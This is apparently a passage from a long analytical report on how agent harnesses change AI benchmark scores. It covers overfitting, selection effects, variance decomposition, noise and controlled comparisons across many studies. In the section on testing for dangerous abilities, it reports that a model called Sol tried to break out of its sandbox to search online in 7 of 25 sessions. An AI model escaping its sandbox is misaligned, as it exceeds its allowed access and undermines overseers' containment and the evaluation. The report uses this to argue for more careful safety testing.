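The main objection is overfitting, which happens when developers adjust a harness so closely to particular tasks that the gains don't carry over to others. In a test with Duke University, a hand-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew. On an unfamiliar game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The 97.1% score shows that the model could read the grid and operate the controls, so its failure on the other game suggests that the builders' strategy did not transfer. However, the unfamiliar game may have been harder. A convincing test would need many known and unknown games of similar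 difficulty.

Later harnesses did well on all 25 public games. Two of them appear to have raised Opus 5's score from about 30% to nearly 100%, but both comparisons change the games along with the harness. The official 30.2% comes from hidden games, while Berman's harness was run on public ones. The other harness, from the open-source agent toolkit Strands Agents, has a reported score of 99.95% with every level completed. That run was almost certainly also on public games, since ARC Prize gives very few outsiders access to the hidden ones. Neither result shows how Opus 5 would do on hidden games in either harness.

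The harnesses differ in how easily they can be overfit to the benchmark. Berman's contained no code written for ARC-AGI-3, so little in it could be overfit, although Opus 5 may have been trained on the public games. Bedi's gave its agents far more help. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% by learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written, so its score is weak evidence that it could work out an unfamiliar game alone.

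The competition offers better evidence that a specialised harness can transfer. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, and the competition's private leaderboard uses hidden games, so a harness made for this benchmark can evidently work on unseen games of the same kind. The result doesn't show whether such a harness would work on other kinds of task.

ARC Prize runs its own overfitting check before it verifies an outside entry. On ARC-AGI-3, the entry's scores on the public games and the hidden Semi-Private games must be within 15 points of each other. A harness that dropped from 99% on the public games to 85% on the hidden ones would pass, even though the hidden games are supposed to be easier.

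### Picking the best of several harnesses

Trying many harnesses on the test tasks and reporting the best result can inflate a score, even if nobody designs a harness around particular tasks.

Suppose ten harnesses are equally good, and each gives a model a 50% chance of passing any task. On a test of 25 tasks, the standard deviation of a score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25) = 0.10, or 10 points. The highest of ten independent scores is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning harness will score about 65%, although it is no better than the others. With 100 tasks, the standard deviation is 5 points and the winner scores about 58%. Real harnesses tend to pass and fail the same tasks, so the winner's score is usually inflated by less than this.

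Replaying failed tasks has a similar effect. An agent that passes 60% of tasks will reach 84% if it gets a second try at every failure (1 − 0.4² = 0.84). Zeng and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 first, replayed every game that scored below 80 with Claude Fable 5, and kept the higher score, for a combined result of 98.98%. They disclose this rule, but it depends on knowing the score, which an agent doing real work seldom does. Berman also reports 99.3% for Opus 5 with two attempts per game, which should not be compared with another agent's score from a single attempt.

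Evaluators can correct this inflation with held-out tasks, which are not used to build or choose the harness. They tune on separate development tasks, choose one harness, and then run it on the held-out tasks. In the example with ten equal harnesses, the winner's score would fall back to 50% on average. If evaluators resume tuning after seeing the result and then test on the same tasks again, those tasks have become development tasks. For this reason, ARC Prize's policy is that providers should not use its tests as a development tool.

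A comparison of models can be unfair even on held-out tasks, because tuning a harness also produces real improvements that carry over to new tasks. A model whose harness went through 50 rounds of tuning may keep an advantage over a model whose harness went through two. SWE-agent's developers, for example, built their interface around GPT-4 Turbo before trying Claude 3 Opus in it.

Equal tuning budgets address this problem by giving each model the same number of harness versions, the same development tasks and the same amount of engineering time. Evaluators should say which quantity they held equal, because equal spending would give an expensive model fewer trials. A comparison needs both remedies. With equal budgets alone, both models' scores would still be inflated, and one might be inflated more if its results vary more from run to run.

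### Testing for dangerous abilities

A safety evaluator often asks about one model at a time, for instance whether it could break into a company's network. In the earlier notation, the evaluator wants to know whether the largest B(M, H), over the harnesses a misuser could build, is above some danger level. The model's rank doesn't matter, so it's fine if another model was tested with a better harness. But if the harness is weak, a dangerous model can score below the danger level.

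Suppose the public games of ARC-AGI-3 tested a dangerous skill, and a score of 50% marked the danger level. GPT-5.6 would have been judged safe in both the official harness, where it scored 13.3%, and OpenAI's, where it scored 38.3%. It then scored 73.7% in Berman's harness, though an evaluator who had just seen the score almost triple might well have thought the model was near its limit. Leaving aside luck and cheating, a success in any harness shows that the model can perform the task with those tools, while a failure doesn't rule out success in a different harness.

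People who misuse a model also have more time than its evaluators. ARC Prize published its score for Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. By 13 August, Berman had reported 96.2% with the same model weights and released the code for anyone to use. A safety evaluator should therefore leave a margin below the danger level, expect better harnesses to appear after a model's release, and repeat the test when they appear.

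A minimal harness can hide dangerous behaviour as well as ability. In 7 of 25 sessions in Berman's test, Sol tried to get out of its sandbox, a closed environment without internet access, to look for answers online. 凤凰网 reports that Opus 5 never did. ARC Prize also found no evidence of GPT-6 Astra trying to escape in PRO-LONG. A model that can only choose moves in a game has no way to attempt an escape, so its good behaviour there is weak evidence that it would behave well as an agent that can run code.

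Overfitting and repeated tries can make a model look more dangerous than it is. That error may delay a useful product, but a developer can correct it later. A developer who underestimates the danger and releases the model's weights cannot recall them once others have copied them. Measuring success over repeated tries may even be right, because an attacker who can see at once whether a break-in has worked can try again. In that case, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts matters more than the chance of success in one.

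Equal treatment matters again when a developer argues that a new model is safe to release because it is no more capable than models already available. This argument compares models, and it will understate the added risk if the older models were tested with a better harness.

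## Calculating how much is due to the model and how much to the harness

A locked-harness comparison ranks models in one harness, but it doesn't show how much that harness contributed to the scores or whether another harness would have changed the order. To find out, an evaluator needs a factorial comparison, which runs each of several models in each of several harnesses.

### Two models in two harnesses

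In one version of the earlier example with the invented models A and B, good tools add 10 points to A's score and only 2 to B's.

| | Poor tools | Good tools | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| Model B | 55% | 57% | 56% |
| Mean | 52.5% | 58.5% | 55.5% |

A main effect is the average effect of changing one part. Good tools add 10 points to model A's score and 2 to model B's, so the main effect of the tools is 6 points. B leads by 5 points with poor tools and trails by 3 with good ones, so the main effect of the model is 1 point in B's favour. The interaction is the difference between the two models' gains from good tools, which is 8 points.

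In symbols, the score of model m in harness h is

y(m, h) = μ + α(m) + β(h) + γ(m, h)

Here μ is the mean of all the scores, α(m) is the model's mean minus μ, and β(h) is the harness's mean minus μ. The interaction γ(m, h) is what remains of the score after subtracting those three terms. For model A with good tools, the score is 60 = 55.5 − 0.5 + 3 + 2.

A main effect can be a poor guide to any particular case. B's average lead is 1 point, but B doesn't lead by 1 point in either harness. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that the harness had almost no effect on safety test scores when averaged over models and benchmarks, but that the interaction between harness and benchmark was 3.2 times as large as this main effect. The harness made the largest difference for a DeepSeek model on the TruthfulQA benchmark, changing its score by 47.5 points.

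### Three models in three harnesses

Zhang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, chosen to keep the full benchmark's mix of difficulty. Each of the nine model-harness pairs attempted every task twice. The paper lists the harnesses' settings using the Harness Card, a disclosure form it proposes.

- The Minimal harness keeps every step in order, up to about 200,000 tokens. It shows the model long descriptions of all the tools, passes on raw error messages and does not retry failed calls.
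- The Improved harness limits the context to about 32,000 tokens, summarises older steps and retrieves the five most relevant ones by keyword. It shows short schemas for relevant tools only, puts errors in a fixed format and retries some failed calls.
- The Full harness does all this and adds a self-check at every step. It also validates the output, watches for repeated actions and contradictions, and can return the run to an earlier checkpoint.

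| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| Mean | 53.2% | 58.0% | 63.2% | 58.1% |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, here in squared percentage points. It divides into three parts:

- **Model.** The models' means are 0.06 above, 0.89 above and 0.94 below the overall mean. The average of the three squares is 0.56.
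- **Harness.** The harnesses' means are 4.94 below, 0.11 below and 5.06 above it. The average of the squares is 16.67.
- **Interaction.** The main effects predict 58.11 + 0.06 + 5.06 = 63.2% for GLM-5.1 in the Full harness. It scored 65.5%, which leaves 2.3 points. Squaring the nine remainders of this kind and averaging them gives 1.81.

The three parts add up to 19.04, the variance of the nine scores. The sum is exact because every model ran in every harness, so the effects of each kind sum to zero and the products between them cancel. The model accounts for 2.9% of the variance, the harness for 87.6% and the interaction for 9.5%.

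### What the ratio of 7.8 contains

Zhang and colleagues summarise the grid differently, by comparing two variances. The variance of each model's scores across the harnesses (HV) averages 18.48, and the variance of each harness's scores across the models (MV) averages 2.37. Average HV is therefore 7.8 times average MV.

Both averages include the interaction. With the model fixed, a score differs from that model's mean by the harness effect plus the interaction, β + γ. Squaring this and averaging over the grid gives 16.67 + 1.81 = 18.48. With the harness fixed, the same calculation gives 0.56 + 1.81 = 2.37, so about three quarters of what looks like model variance is interaction. *MedicalHarness* (Wang et al.) proves that the averages split this way for any complete grid with equal numbers of runs.

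The overlap adds the same amount to both averages, so it changes their ratio but not which one is larger. The ratio of the main effects alone is 16.67 / 0.56, or about 30. Readers could easily mistake 7.8 for this ratio, because the paper also uses the labels HV and MV for the main effects alone in its formula for total variance. But 30 would be a poor headline figure too, because the denominator, 0.56, is so small that chance could change it severalfold.

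### How the selection affects the ratio

Zhang and colleagues argue that the harness often matters at least as much as the model when comparable frontier models do long tasks. Their grid of models and harnesses supports this for the agents they tested, but their selection favoured a high ratio of harness effect to model effect.

They picked the three models because their scores on a coding leaderboard were almost equal, at 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6. Models with nearly equal scores on one coding test will probably score similarly on another, so a small model variance was likely. If a fourth model had scored 10 points below the average of the other three in every harness, the average MV would have risen from 2.37 to 20.5. The average HV would hardly have changed, at 18.0, and the ratio of HV to MV would have fallen to 0.9.

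The Minimal harness, a deliberately bare baseline, has the opposite effect on the harness variance (HV). Without it, HV averages 9.0 and MV averages 2.7, so the ratio of HV to MV is 3.3.

The paper limits its thesis to comparable models and does not claim that 7.8 is universal. A developer choosing between such models may gain more from improving the harness than from switching models, but the result is not evidence that harnesses matter more in general. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers several benchmarks, found that the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harness. The harness-to-model ratio can also cross 1 within a single study. On one set of medical tasks, it fell from 1.45 to 0.64 when Wang and colleagues went from three models to five.

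The limit to comparable models is also problematic because Zhang and colleagues judge comparability by leaderboard scores, which they acknowledge depend on harnesses too.

### Sampling error

Each score in the grid is based on 200 attempts, so one more success would raise it by 0.5 points. This matters for the paper's count of ranking reversals. Three pairs of models and three pairs of harnesses give nine comparisons, and the models' ranking reversed between harnesses in six of them.

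Three of the six reversals in the averaged scores depend on a gap of 0.5 points. GLM-5.1 beat Kimi K2.6 by that much in the Minimal harness, and Kimi beat GPT-5.4 by that much in the Improved one. In the first of the two runs, both pairs were tied. If a tie doesn't count as a reversal, the first run has three reversals and the second has six. The other three reversals in the averaged scores involve gaps of 2 to 5 points.

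To judge whether gaps of that size could be due to chance, an evaluator has to consider what *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise is the variation between repeated runs of the same agent. Data noise arises because the tasks are a sample, and another sample might have been easier.

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of passing each task in one half of a large pool and a 20% chance in the other half, so its true success rate is 55%. On 100 randomly chosen tasks, prediction noise and data noise each have a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Because variances add, the total standard deviation is 5.0 points. Running every task ten times reduces the prediction noise to 1.1 points but leaves the data noise at 3.5.

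#### Comparing the grid with chance

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured prediction noise by running three models in two harnesses, at two randomness settings, ten times each on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The standard deviation between runs of the same agent ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Setting the randomness to zero did not remove the variation. In one example, the reasoning in two runs was identical for the first 93 tokens, then differed slightly in wording. One run searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

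With a fifth as many tasks, the standard deviation should be √5 times as large, or 3.4 points at the median. Averaging two runs reduces it to 2.4 points, a variance of 5.6. If all nine agents in the 3 × 3 grid were equally good, their scores would still differ by chance. On average, the calculation would attribute two ninths of the noise variance to the model, two ninths to the harness and four ninths to their interaction.

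| Part | Zhang and colleagues' grid | Expected from chance, lowest noise | Expected from chance, median noise | Expected from chance, highest noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.56 | 0.27 | 1.25 | 1.80 |
| Harness | 16.67 | 0.27 | 1.25 | 1.80 |
| Interaction | 1.81 | 0.54 | 2.50 | 3.60 |

The harness part is much larger than chance would produce at any of these noise levels. At the median level, the model part and the interaction are both smaller than chance would produce on average. On this estimate, the grid shows that the harnesses differ, but it can't show that the models differ or that any model suits one harness better than another.

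The grid's repeated runs suggest much less noise. The two runs in each of the nine cells differ by at most one task in 100, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 points per run. If that is right, the differences between models are probably real, at least on these 100 tasks.

But such close agreement is surprising. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development agents, 11.5% of tasks changed between pass and fail when the same model ran twice with randomness set to zero. If 11 or 12 tasks in 100 change in random directions, the two totals typically differ by about three, so it would be very unlikely for all nine cells to differ by at most one. The models in those cells may have been more consistent. However, the paper reporting the nine cells describes its two runs as "final" and refers to "selected final artifacts". If the authors chose the two runs from a larger set, their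 agreement could understate the noise.

The two runs give ratios of 8.7 and 6.8, which the paper takes as a sign that averaging did not create the pattern. Both runs used the same 100 tasks, though, so they give little evidence of how the ratio would vary with other tasks.

### Reducing the error

The easiest remedy is to give every agent the same tasks, as Zhang and colleagues did. A hard task then lowers every agent's score, so much of the data noise cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from another. In the example with easy and hard tasks, data noise would add 4.9 points to the standard deviation of the difference between two agents tested on separate samples. It would add nothing if both agents did the same tasks and one was better by the same amount on each. In practice, some tasks are harder for one agent than for another, so some data noise remains.

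Repeated runs reduce the prediction noise. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that nine runs per agent on 500 tasks are enough to detect a true difference of 2 points four times out of five, at their median noise level and the usual 5% threshold. With 100 tasks, about 44 runs are needed. Both designs need about the same number of attempts, but using 500 tasks also reduces the data noise, so adding tasks is better than adding runs if the benchmark has enough of them. This need not be expensive, as the nine agents in Zhang and colleagues' grid cost $216 in total.

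An evaluator can estimate the remaining data noise with the bootstrap, which resamples the tasks. A program draws 100 tasks at random from the original 100, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the agents' results on each drawn task together, recalculates the gap or ratio, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recalculated values form the interval. Wang and colleagues used 20,000 draws to compare the best harness with the runner-up for each model and type of medical task, and only 2 of the 20 intervals excluded a gap of zero. The method requires each agent's result on every task, so readers can't apply it to a table of nine percentages.

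### Separating the interaction from repeated runs

A grid with one run per cell can't separate interaction from luck, since either could explain why a particular agent did better than the main effects predict. Wang and colleagues therefore ran five models in five harnesses three times each and added a term for the individual run:

y(m, h, r) = μ + α(m) + β(h) + γ(m, h) + ε(m, h, r)

Now γ uses the average of a cell's runs, and ε is the difference between run r and that average. Squaring each kind of term and adding over all the runs gives four sums, which together equal the total variation. For the two runs in Zhang and colleagues' grid, the first three parts stay the same and the new run-to-run part is 0.17.

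Averaging three runs per cell still leaves some luck in the other parts of the variation. With five models, five harnesses and three runs, chance alone would produce an interaction part about a third as large as the run-to-run part (16/50, if all cells are equally noisy). Wang and colleagues attribute 12% of the variation to interaction and 18% to repeated runs, on average across their four types of task, so luck may account for about 6 of the 12 percentage points.

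Zhang and colleagues recommend another measure of the interaction, partial eta squared, which divides the interaction by the sum of interaction and error. For their grid, this gives 1.81 / (1.81 + 0.17) = 0.92, although the interaction accounts for less than a tenth of the variance. The measure is high because the formula leaves out the harness effect and the two runs agree closely. They warn that it is biased upwards in small grids and recommend reporting it with an interval and a count of reversals.

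### When the harnesses stand for others

All these calculations describe only the harnesses in the grid. To find out which model would do best in untested harnesses, a laboratory has to treat the tested ones as a sample. The usual tool is a mixed-effects model, which assumes that the effects of harnesses, or of particular model and harness pairs, come from a common distribution and estimates how widely they vary.

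Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied this approach to 22 benchmarks. They measure reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of the variation in models' average scores that would persist with new tasks and new harnesses:

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task) / T + V(model × harness) / H + V(rest) / (T × H)]

V stands for a variance, T is the number of tasks and H is the number of harnesses. Adding tasks shrinks the second and fourth terms in the brackets, but only adding harnesses shrinks the interaction between model and harness. For example, if the model variance is 1 and the interaction variance is 0.5, reliability with one harness can't exceed 1 / 1.5 = 0.67, however many tasks there are. With four harnesses, the limit is 1 / 1.125 = 0.89.

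On these benchmarks, rankings of complete agents had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99, but rankings of the underlying models had reliabilities of only 0.15 to 0.84. Even infinitely many tasks of the same kind would have raised the reliabilities of the model rankings by at most 0.10. These estimates are uncertain because nine of the benchmarks had only two or three harnesses each, which is too few to estimate reliably how much harnesses vary in general. The formula also assumes that the tested harnesses resemble those a future user will choose.

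### Changing one component at a time

A factorial comparison of whole harnesses does not show which component of a harness caused a difference in success. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, average success was 4.8 points higher with the Improved harness than with the Minimal one, but the Improved harness changed the history, tool schemas, error messages and retries together. Their logs suggest that it led to fewer malformed outputs and smaller edits, but do not show how much each change would have helped by itself.

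Wang and colleagues built MH-Lab, a simple harness with separate switches for summarising the history, keeping a plan and showing tools directly. They ran ablations, comparing the full harness with versions that each lacked one component.

A component can affect the results only if the harness uses it. In the commercial and open-source harnesses they tested, summarising happened in only 2 to 5% of runs, because most histories fitted in the context window. Turning it off could therefore change the success rate by at most 2 to 5 points, which they could hardly have detected with 69 to 96 pairs of runs. In MH-Lab they limited the input to 65,536 tokens to make summarising necessary on long tasks, so the results apply only when context space is limited, as in Lewis's test with small context windows.

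Removing one component at a time also misses interactions between components. For example, discarding reasoning and truncating the history may interact. Finding every interaction among three switches requires testing all eight combinations.

### Working from incomplete tables

Complete grids are rare because developers usually submit a model to a leaderboard in one harness of their choice. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, try to separate the two parts anyway. They use item response theory, a method for scoring school exams in which students may answer different questions. Each model, harness and task gets a number, and the log-odds of success are

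ability of the model + ability of the harness − difficulty of the task

Harnesses and models that appear on several leaderboards link those leaderboards. If model A has run in one harness with good tools and another with poor tools, but model B has run only in the one with poor tools, A's gain from the good tools is an estimate of how much B would gain from them.

The method assumes that the model and the harness don't interact. In the example, B would score 65% with good tools if it gained 10 percentage points as A did, but it scores 57%. Working in log-odds avoids treating every difference in percentage-point gains as an interaction. The same increase of 1 in log-odds raises a 50% chance of success to 73% but a 90% chance only to 96%.

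Ge and colleagues tested the additivity assumption by predicting results for combinations missing from their data. On SWE-bench Verified, their method gave a randomly chosen success a higher predicted chance than a randomly chosen failure 93.0% of the time. Using only each task's average success rate achieved 85.2%. The method predicts well, but this is weak evidence of additivity because much of the accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are hard. In a related test, adding the two abilities scored 93.9%, while using only the larger or only the smaller scored 93.7%. Because the test barely distinguishes these rules, it would probably miss a moderate interaction between the two abilities.

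If a harness appears with only one model, no method can separate their contributions, because the results determine only the sum of their abilities. This was true of at least 46 of the 72 harnesses in Ge and colleagues' analysis, since each appeared only once. Harnesses that appeared once with a strong model tended to get high ratings, perhaps because they were credited with some of the model's ability.

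Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, tested whether to include a term for each pair of model and harness. Data from 166 SWE-bench Verified runs clearly favoured including it, so the effects of model and harness do not simply add. But the pair term accounted for only 9% of the variance in ability, and part of that may be noise or differences between versions of a harness.

The shares attributed to the model and the harness changed greatly when Bulut kept only a set of 35 runs in which every model was paired with at least two harnesses and every harness with at least two models.

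| Runs included | Model | Harness | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| The 35 linked runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| 95% interval for the linked runs | 54 to 93% | 2 to 39% | 2 to 14% |

The linked runs are the better evidence, although their intervals are wide. Their harness share is 14%, far below the 87.6% in Zhang and colleagues' grid. This is probably largely because leaderboard models differ much more in ability than the grid's three models, which were chosen to be similar in ability.

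For 36 combinations left out of the fitting, the success rates predicted by Bulut's method were off by 7.4 points on average. Predictions that used the average of the same model's other runs were off by 7.2 points, so knowing the harness did not improve these predictions.

Ge and colleagues expect the additive assumption to weaken as more developers train models alongside specialised harnesses. Bjarnason and colleagues' data include a case where it already fails badly. DeepSWE-preview was trained in a harness called R2E-Gym. It solved 31.4% of tasks in a minimal harness and 34.4% in R2E-Gym, a gain of three percentage points. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% in the minimal harness, so if the effects were additive, it should have solved about 66.5% in R2E-Gym. It solved 34.9%. Each figure averages ten runs on 500 tasks, so chance cannot explain such a large difference.

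## What controlled comparisons have found

Several research groups have run the same models in two or more complete harnesses on the same tasks. In some of these comparisons, switching harnesses changed a model's success rate by more than 40 percentage points, while in others it made no detectable difference.

### A specialised harness against a general one

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, reported the largest gaps. They carried out 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks. On two, they ran each model both in a harness built for that kind of task and in a "generalist" harness, which used the same tools and nearly the same prompts on every benchmark. For one of the two, SWE-bench Verified Mini (a random 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified), the specialised harness was SWE-agent. The generalist harness could run shell commands and Python, edit files and search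 the web, for up to 200 steps.

| Model | SWE-agent | Generalist harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, low effort | 54% | 6% | 48 |
| o3 | 46% | 0% | 46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44% | 2% | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 12% | 34 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% | 26% | 24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24% | 2% | 22 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 24% | 10% | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 42% | 12 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 6% | −6 |

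Most of these scores come from a single run of 50 tasks, so each task is worth 2 points. If the two harnesses had run on separate samples of tasks, the standard error of GPT-5's gap would be √(0.46 × 0.54 / 50 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 50), or about 8 points, and the gap of 34 points is about four times that. For Opus 4.1 the standard error would be about 10 points, so its 12-point gap could be due to chance. The harness also affects the ranking. In SWE-agent, o4-mini ties with the far more expensive Opus 4.1, but in the generalist harness it trails by 36 points.

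On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web search and file reading, models often scored higher in the generalist harness than in Open Deep Research, a harness made for such questions. This was true of six of the nine combinations of model and effort setting for which Kapoor and colleagues report scores in both harnesses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet at high effort scored 64.2% in the generalist harness and 35.8% in Open Deep Research, but Claude Opus 4 scored 30.3% in the generalist harness and 57.6% in Open Deep Research. A harness that greatly lowers a model's score on one benchmark can therefore be the better choice on another.

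A specialised harness can also lose its advantage. The second benchmark was CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published research. The specialised CORE-Agent beat the generalist harness there in 9 of 12 comparisons. But an outside researcher ran the newer Claude Opus 4.5 in a harness based on Claude Code, which "drastically outperforms" CORE-Agent, according to the results page, *CORE-Bench Hard*. Some of that improvement came from correcting grading errors by hand, not from the harness.

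Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, reports smaller but still substantial effects on the full SWE-bench Verified. Changing the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. With nearly 500 tasks, the standard error of the gap between two agents is about 3 points, so chance probably doesn't explain all of either difference. However, these are the largest gaps Epoch AI found, and two harnesses picked at random would usually differ by less.

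Epoch AI also warns that the type of API can affect scores. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference on a customer service benchmark between its own API and the common OpenAI-style one. If an evaluator changes the harness and the API together, the score gap includes both effects. API differences do not explain the gaps on SWE-bench Verified Mini, because Kapoor and colleagues used the same older API for OpenAI's models in both harnesses.

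*SWE-bench Verified* reports that Epoch AI's scores rose significantly in February 2026, when the organization upgraded its harness. It changed the test environments and token limits at the same time, so the rise cannot be attributed to the harness alone.

### Established harnesses against each other

METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents, ran its comparison because readers suspected that commercial products such as Claude Code and Codex would do much better than the two in-house harnesses it normally uses. METR reports a time horizon instead of a success rate. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which an agent succeeds half the time.

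In February 2026, METR compared its ReAct harness with Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.5, and its Triframe harness with Codex, using GPT-5. Both harnesses in each pair had the same tasks and token budget. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe prompts the model for advice before each step, then has it generate and rate several possible actions, and carries out the highest-rated one.

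METR then resampled the results many times. Claude Code had the longer time horizon in about half of the samples (50.7%). Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. This favors Triframe, but a difference at least this large, in either direction, would appear by chance roughly 29% of the time.

Claude Code might have needed more tokens than ReAct and run out of them. To check, METR plotted each agent's score against the tokens it had used, counting every unfinished run as a failure. A curve that flattens well before the limit suggests that a larger budget would add little. Claude Code's curve had not clearly flattened at its limit of 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the test with 32 million and found that the time horizon barely changed.

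METR inspected transcripts from tasks where the commercial harnesses had done much worse than its own, and it restored credit for correct answers that the scoring program had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks. This check could only help Claude Code and Codex, yet they still did not outperform METR's harnesses. However, METR compared them with what seems to be the better of its two harnesses for each model. Preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 does the reverse.

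METR concludes that the difference probably isn't huge, but it could still be large by the standards of other studies. If each doubling of task length lowers an agent's log-odds of success by 0.5, an agent whose time horizon doubles would go from 50% to 62% success on tasks at its old horizon. A harness could add several percentage points on such tasks without METR's test detecting it.

Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, also found small differences in success rates but very large ones in token use. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, on 50 command-line tasks. Within each model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses, and the 95% interval included zero for every gap except the largest. One harness could use up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. With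 50 tasks, a gap of 8 points is four tasks, so this test could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

The harnesses also failed in different ways, and the pattern was the same for both models. Goose mostly made reasoning errors, OpenHands-SDK failed to verify its work or ran out of turns, and OpenCode tended to idle until time ran out. Two harnesses with the same success rate may therefore need different fixes.

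### Effects that change with the model

An average over models can hide large effects in opposite directions. Kapoor and colleagues tested two harnesses, SeeAct and Browser-Use, on Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites. SeeAct works from screenshots, and Browser-Use controls the browser through an automation library.

| Model | SeeAct | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 32.0% |
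| o3 | 39.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.3% | 36.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3% | 38.3% |
| Mean | 35.3% | 35.1% |

Averaged over the five models, scores in SeeAct and Browser-Use differ by 0.2 points, but three of the models gain or lose about 10 points between the two. GPT-5 beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 14 points in SeeAct and trails it by 6 in Browser-Use. The standard error of each model's change is about 4 points, so the 10-point effects are probably real. However, live websites can change between runs, which adds uncertainty that the standard error doesn't include.

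*Harness-Bench* covers more harnesses, testing ten models in seven of them on 274 office and software tasks, with partial credit for unfinished work. Every harness received the same files, instructions and randomness setting, and a limit of 150 turns. Each kept its own prompts, tools and method of shortening the context history, which started at 200,000 tokens. The last column below gives the gap that remains after leaving out each model's worst harness.

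| Model | Best harness | Worst harness | Gap in points | Gap without the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenClaw, 73.1 | Nanobot, 66.5 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Goose, 69.6 | Nanobot, 64.2 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Code, 69.5 | Nanobot, 64.5 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | OpenCode, 70.3 | Nanobot, 61.8 | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Goose, 69.9 | Codex, 64.8 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
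| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Codex, 69.5 | OpenClaw, 64.3 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Codex, 68.3 | Nanobot, 60.9 | 7.4 | 3.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | OpenCode, 69.5 | Claude Code, 60.0 | 9.5 | 4.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Hermes, 59.6 | Nanobot, 52.2 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | OpenCode, 65.1 | Goose, 25.9 | 39.2 | 30.8 |

Six of the seven harnesses are the best for at least one model. Much of that variety may be luck, because each agent attempted each task only once. At the median noise level that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, scores from repeated runs on 274 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 2.0 points. The best and worst of seven equally good harnesses would differ by about 2.7 standard deviations, or 5.5 points, by chance. Scores with partial credit are probably less noisy, but chance could still account for a good part of the smaller gaps.

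*Harness-Bench* found a similar result on held-out tasks. It used some of its tasks to choose a harness for each model, then compared those choices with a single harness for all models on the remaining tasks. The mean score changed by no more than 0.14 points, but the share of tasks completed in full rose by 2.5 to 2.7 points. Matching the harness to the model therefore seems to help more with finishing tasks than with average progress on them.

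Qwen's 39-point gap is much too large to be luck. In Goose, Qwen repeatedly called file-reading tools that exist in OpenCode but not in Goose. Other models in Goose read the files through the shell instead. The study inspected 261 Qwen runs in Goose and found these calls on 33 tasks. Even if the calls had turned full credit into zero on all 33, they would explain only about 13 points. In other runs, Qwen worked out the right decisions but kept reconsidering the details and never wrote its decisions into a file.

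Wang and colleagues controlled conditions more tightly in their study of medical tasks. They ran all the models on their own machines and used the same serving software, context window and one-hour limit for every harness. The harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. The rest came from the model and from differences between repeated runs.

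The harness's effect also depended on the kind of task. On 23 questions about long patient histories, Gemma 4 scored 77% in Codex and 49% in a harness called ZeroClaw. On 28 clinical data workflows, it scored 0 or 1% in those two harnesses and two others, because the tasks were too hard for it. Wang and colleagues also found that harnesses usually differed more in how often the agent answered at all than in how well it did on the questions it answered in every harness.

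### A 28-point gap on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three harnesses on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. The first harness was a plain ReAct loop, the second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a complete plan before acting. Starace reports that the choice of harness changed Claude Opus 4.7's success rate by up to 28 points on the harder of two levels.

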